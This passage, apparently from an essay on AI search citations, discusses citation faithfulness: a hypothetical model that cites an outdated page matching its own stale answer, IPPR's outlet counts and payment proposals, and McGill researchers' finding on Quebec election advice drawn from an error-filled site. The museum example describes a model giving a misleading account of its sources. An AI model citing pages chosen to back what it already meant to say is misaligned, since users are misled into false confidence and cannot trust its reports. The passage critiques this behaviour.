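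A citation can support an answer and still mislead if the model chose the page because it matched what the model was already going to say. Suppose a search returns five pages about a museum, and four of them give its new closing time, 5pm. The model writes the old time, 6pm, from its training and links to the one page that hasn't been updated. A user who opens that page becomes more confident in the wrong time and arrives after the museum has closed. Requiring the assistant to report disagreement among the pages it retrieves would prevent this, whether or not its citations were faithful.

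Faithfulness matters more to people who use citations to study or pay for sources. IPPR, a think tank, counted which outlets the assistants cited and concluded that ChatGPT "draws more on" some outlets than on the BBC. That conclusion assumes that the assistants used the sources they cited. IPPR also wants AI companies to pay for the news they use. If they paid per citation, a publisher could earn money for a page that only matched what the model had learned from another publisher's page.

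A citation can also pass all three tests and still lead to a bad source. During Quebec's 2026 election, almost all of the province's newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI, according to McGill University researchers quoted in Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*. A faithful link would at least have let voters trace the advice, but they would still have had to open the site and recognise that it was unreliable.
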